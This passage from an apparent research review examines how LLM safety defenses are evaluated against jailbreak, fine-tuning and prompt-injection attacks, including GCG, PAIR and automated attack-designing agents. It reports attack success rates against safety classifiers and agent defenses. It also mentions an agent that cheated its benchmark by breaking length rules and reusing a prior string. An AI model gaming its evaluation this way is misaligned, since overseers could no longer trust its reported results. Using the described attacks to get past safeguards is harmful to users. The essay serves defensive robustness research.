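| Templates | 86% → 83% | 21.2 → 24.5 |
| PAIR | 98% → 75% | 31.3 → 44.8 |
| GCG | 36% → 67% | never reached → 189.0 |

Under PAIR, the original model was more robust at a very small attack budget and the safety-trained model was more robust at a larger one, so a test at a single budget could favor either model.

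The GCG results suggest that safety training made the model easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on natural-language attacks, which GCG's strings don't resemble. But the results fail one of the checks from image research, that an attacker with more access should do at least as well as one with less. GCG requires the weights, and anyone with the weights can also use templates or PAIR, yet GCG reaches only 36% while the others reach 86% and 98%. The likely reason is that GCG ran for only ten steps with 128 candidates each, and the total of 1,280 is 0.5% of the number in a usual run. The safety-trained model may really be weaker against gradient attacks, or it may only fail sooner in a very short search.

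Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, also found that models that rank documents or grade answers could look misleadingly robust when the attacker had a smaller search budget. Their own attacks allowed up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step.

A curve shows the risk only from the attack used to produce it. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no attacks adapted to a defense, and that such attacks would probably produce higher risk estimates. Measuring an attack in computing operations also leaves out the data and expertise it requires, which may be the main obstacle to restoring filtered knowledge.

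Averages over a test set can also hide weak spots. Under the template attack, reaching 50% success on the safety-trained Qwen model took about five times as much effort for harassment as for cybercrime. Developers who write refusals for particular types of harm should report results for each type separately, including types the refusals don't cover.

### Safety Pretraining and Deep Ignorance

The table applies the eight requirements to the original papers on the two best-known methods.

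| Requirement | Safety Pretraining | Deep Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Partly: covers accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, but no deliberate attacker | Yes: the attacker has the weights and up to 305 million tokens of relevant text |
| Untreated model | Yes, with nearly identical post-training, but never under deliberate attack | Yes, under the same attacks |
| Fitted attacks | No | Mostly: fine-tuning on the removed subject, answers supplied in the prompt, and both together |
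| Several budgets | No: one round of fine-tuning on one dataset | Mostly: results throughout the fine-tuning, but only up to 10,000 steps |
| Consistency checks | None reported | Partly: fine-tuning with the same settings quickly undid a weaker defense |
| Human attackers | None reported | None reported |
| Checked judge | No human check reported | Main results need no judge, because they come from multiple-choice questions |
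| Public models | Yes, with most of the safety data | Yes, but without the removed documents |

Maini and colleagues set up a good comparison but ran too few attacks. Their main results chart is headed "Robust Models Against Attacks", but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the safety-pretrained model lost less of its safety behavior by accident than the standard model did.

O'Brien and colleagues kept their claim closer to what they tested. They state how long their models resisted fine-tuning and acknowledge that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case. They also made a real effort to strengthen the attack by trying two kinds of fine-tuning and a version that mixed in harmless text, though adding the harmless text didn't help.

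They stopped the attack before it succeeded, although the 2019 guide recommends continuing until it does. They also did not rescale the weights to make the model learn faster, which Rosati and colleagues did in 2026. No developer can test against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but the models were public, so Rosati and colleagues could try this one without doing any pretraining.

Human attackers probably matter more for testing safety pretraining than for testing filtered models. People are good at finding persuasive or unusual phrasings, which can overcome a refusal but can't supply a missing fact. For a filtered model, experts would be more useful for choosing the fine-tuning data and judging whether the multiple-choice questions represent the dangerous subject.

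### Whether developers can afford this

Most of the requirements need only a treated and an untreated model that already exist, so pretraining doesn't have to be repeated for every test. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor to run ten steps of GCG on 200 requests. The usual 500 steps would take up to 50 times as long, or 150 to 500 hours. By comparison, each 600-billion-token pretraining run by Sam and colleagues took about 5,400 processor-hours, on faster chips. The main fine-tuning attack on the Deep Ignorance models took about 17 hours on two processors.

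The objection is stronger for chance differences between pretraining runs. Repeating an attack on one model doesn't show how much the ASR would vary between models trained separately on the same data. If a developer has pretrained only one model of each kind, a difference of a few points could have nothing to do with the data. Repeating the comparison on smaller models helps, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that to succeed on half the requests, GCG needed 20 times as much compute on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as on a 0.5-billion-parameter one, while template attacks needed only 2.8 times as much.

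Another objection is that fitted attacks take expert labor. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) says that testers can spend weeks assembling attacks and scoring programs by hand. It presents an agent that does this in hours, and reports an ASR of about 85% on Meta's Llama Scout without human-written code. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers work for Dreadnode, which makes the underlying software. Their agent selects from a library of existing attacks, which saves labor but isn't the same as working out how a new defense might fail.

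### AI agents that design attacks

In early 2025, agents could do a little of that harder work. The agent that Carlini and colleagues built for AutoAdvExBench broke 75% of the image defenses that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises, compared with 13% of the real ones. Giving the agents a published attack on the same defense didn't noticeably help.

*Claudini* (2026) describes a large improvement. Researchers gave coding agents more than 30 existing attack methods, their results, and a program to test new ones within a fixed computing budget. The agents wrote search algorithms in the style of GCG, rather than the jailbreaks themselves, and revised them based on the results for about 100 rounds.

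One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agents developed their algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested those algorithms on 40 others. The best existing method got 47.5% of those 40 requests past the classifier, while the best algorithms from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past.

Other algorithms worked on a model the agents had never attacked. The agents developed them by forcing three unrelated models to output random tokens. The researchers then used them for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve defenses Nasr and colleagues broke. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best existing method, even after extensive automatic tuning, succeeded on 82%.

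*Claudini* argues that attacks of this kind should be the minimum that any new defense has to withstand. That is reasonable for defenses with public weights, since these algorithms need access to the weights. But the agents mostly recombined published ideas, and they did much worse without the library. They also cheated. After running out of real improvements, one agent used longer attack strings than the rules allowed and reused its previous best string. Its score improved on the training request but not on new ones, so evaluators need test cases that the agent can't see.

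The researchers also still had to choose the goal by defining the number that the agents minimized. For safety pretraining with SafeBeam, someone would have to notice that this number should include the probability of the harmfulness tag. Newer agents may well notice this themselves if they can read the paper and the code, but none of these experiments tested that.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) automated part of the diagnosis. Their system attacks AI agents through planted text, and its only feedback is whether each attempt worked. Over a few rounds, a language model reviews the earlier attempts, identifies the likely type of defense, and writes a new version. The researchers wanted a test that others could repeat cheaply, and they point out that many of the attacks by Nasr and colleagues needed human help.

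On GPT-4o mini, five of the ten defenses tested kept the attack success rate near zero against fixed attacks. AutoDojo got past four of them at least some of the time, while the fifth, Progent, withstood it. Against the PIGuard filter, AutoDojo raised the rate from 0% to 28%. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same filter on a different model with a larger search, so 28% is unlikely to be the highest rate an attack could reach.

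Automated attacks can also be too weak. *APEX* (2026), which presents another defense for AI agents, tried AutoDojo on a DeepSeek model and found that it did little better than the original fixed attacks. The paper left that test out of its main results because it put too little pressure on the defenses. That was the right decision, since reporting it as an adaptive attack would have given a false impression of robustness. Evaluators should also measure ordinary usefulness during an attack. In the same tests, a competing defense lowered its ASR under adaptive attack largely by blocking more actions, including ones the user wanted.

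Automation has therefore weakened the objection about expert labor without removing it. A developer can now run a serious search with much less effort than in 2025, and a successful search reveals a real weakness. But when a search fails, someone still has to find out whether the defense is strong or the search was poor.

### What fixed sets are good for

A fixed set is well suited to regression testing, which checks whether a change to a model has damaged something that used to work. A developer who runs the same 400 prompts after every round of training will notice if the ASR jumps from 1% to 10%. The fine-tuning test by Maini and colleagues is a good example.

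Fixed sets can also rule out an unsafe model with little effort. The fixed ASR is a lower bound on the adaptive ASR, so if a model complies with 40% of plain requests, evaluators don't need an elaborate attack to show that it is unsafe. The prompts also give attackers a starting point. AutoDojo, for example, starts with existing attacks and improves them.

To compare models, developers can keep the list of harmful requests fixed and run new attacks on each model. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with both HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the two lists ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.91 on every measure, partly because the lists overlap. But changing the attack from PAIR to GCG reversed the order of the two Qwen3-4B models, so for that pair the choice of attack mattered more than the choice of list.
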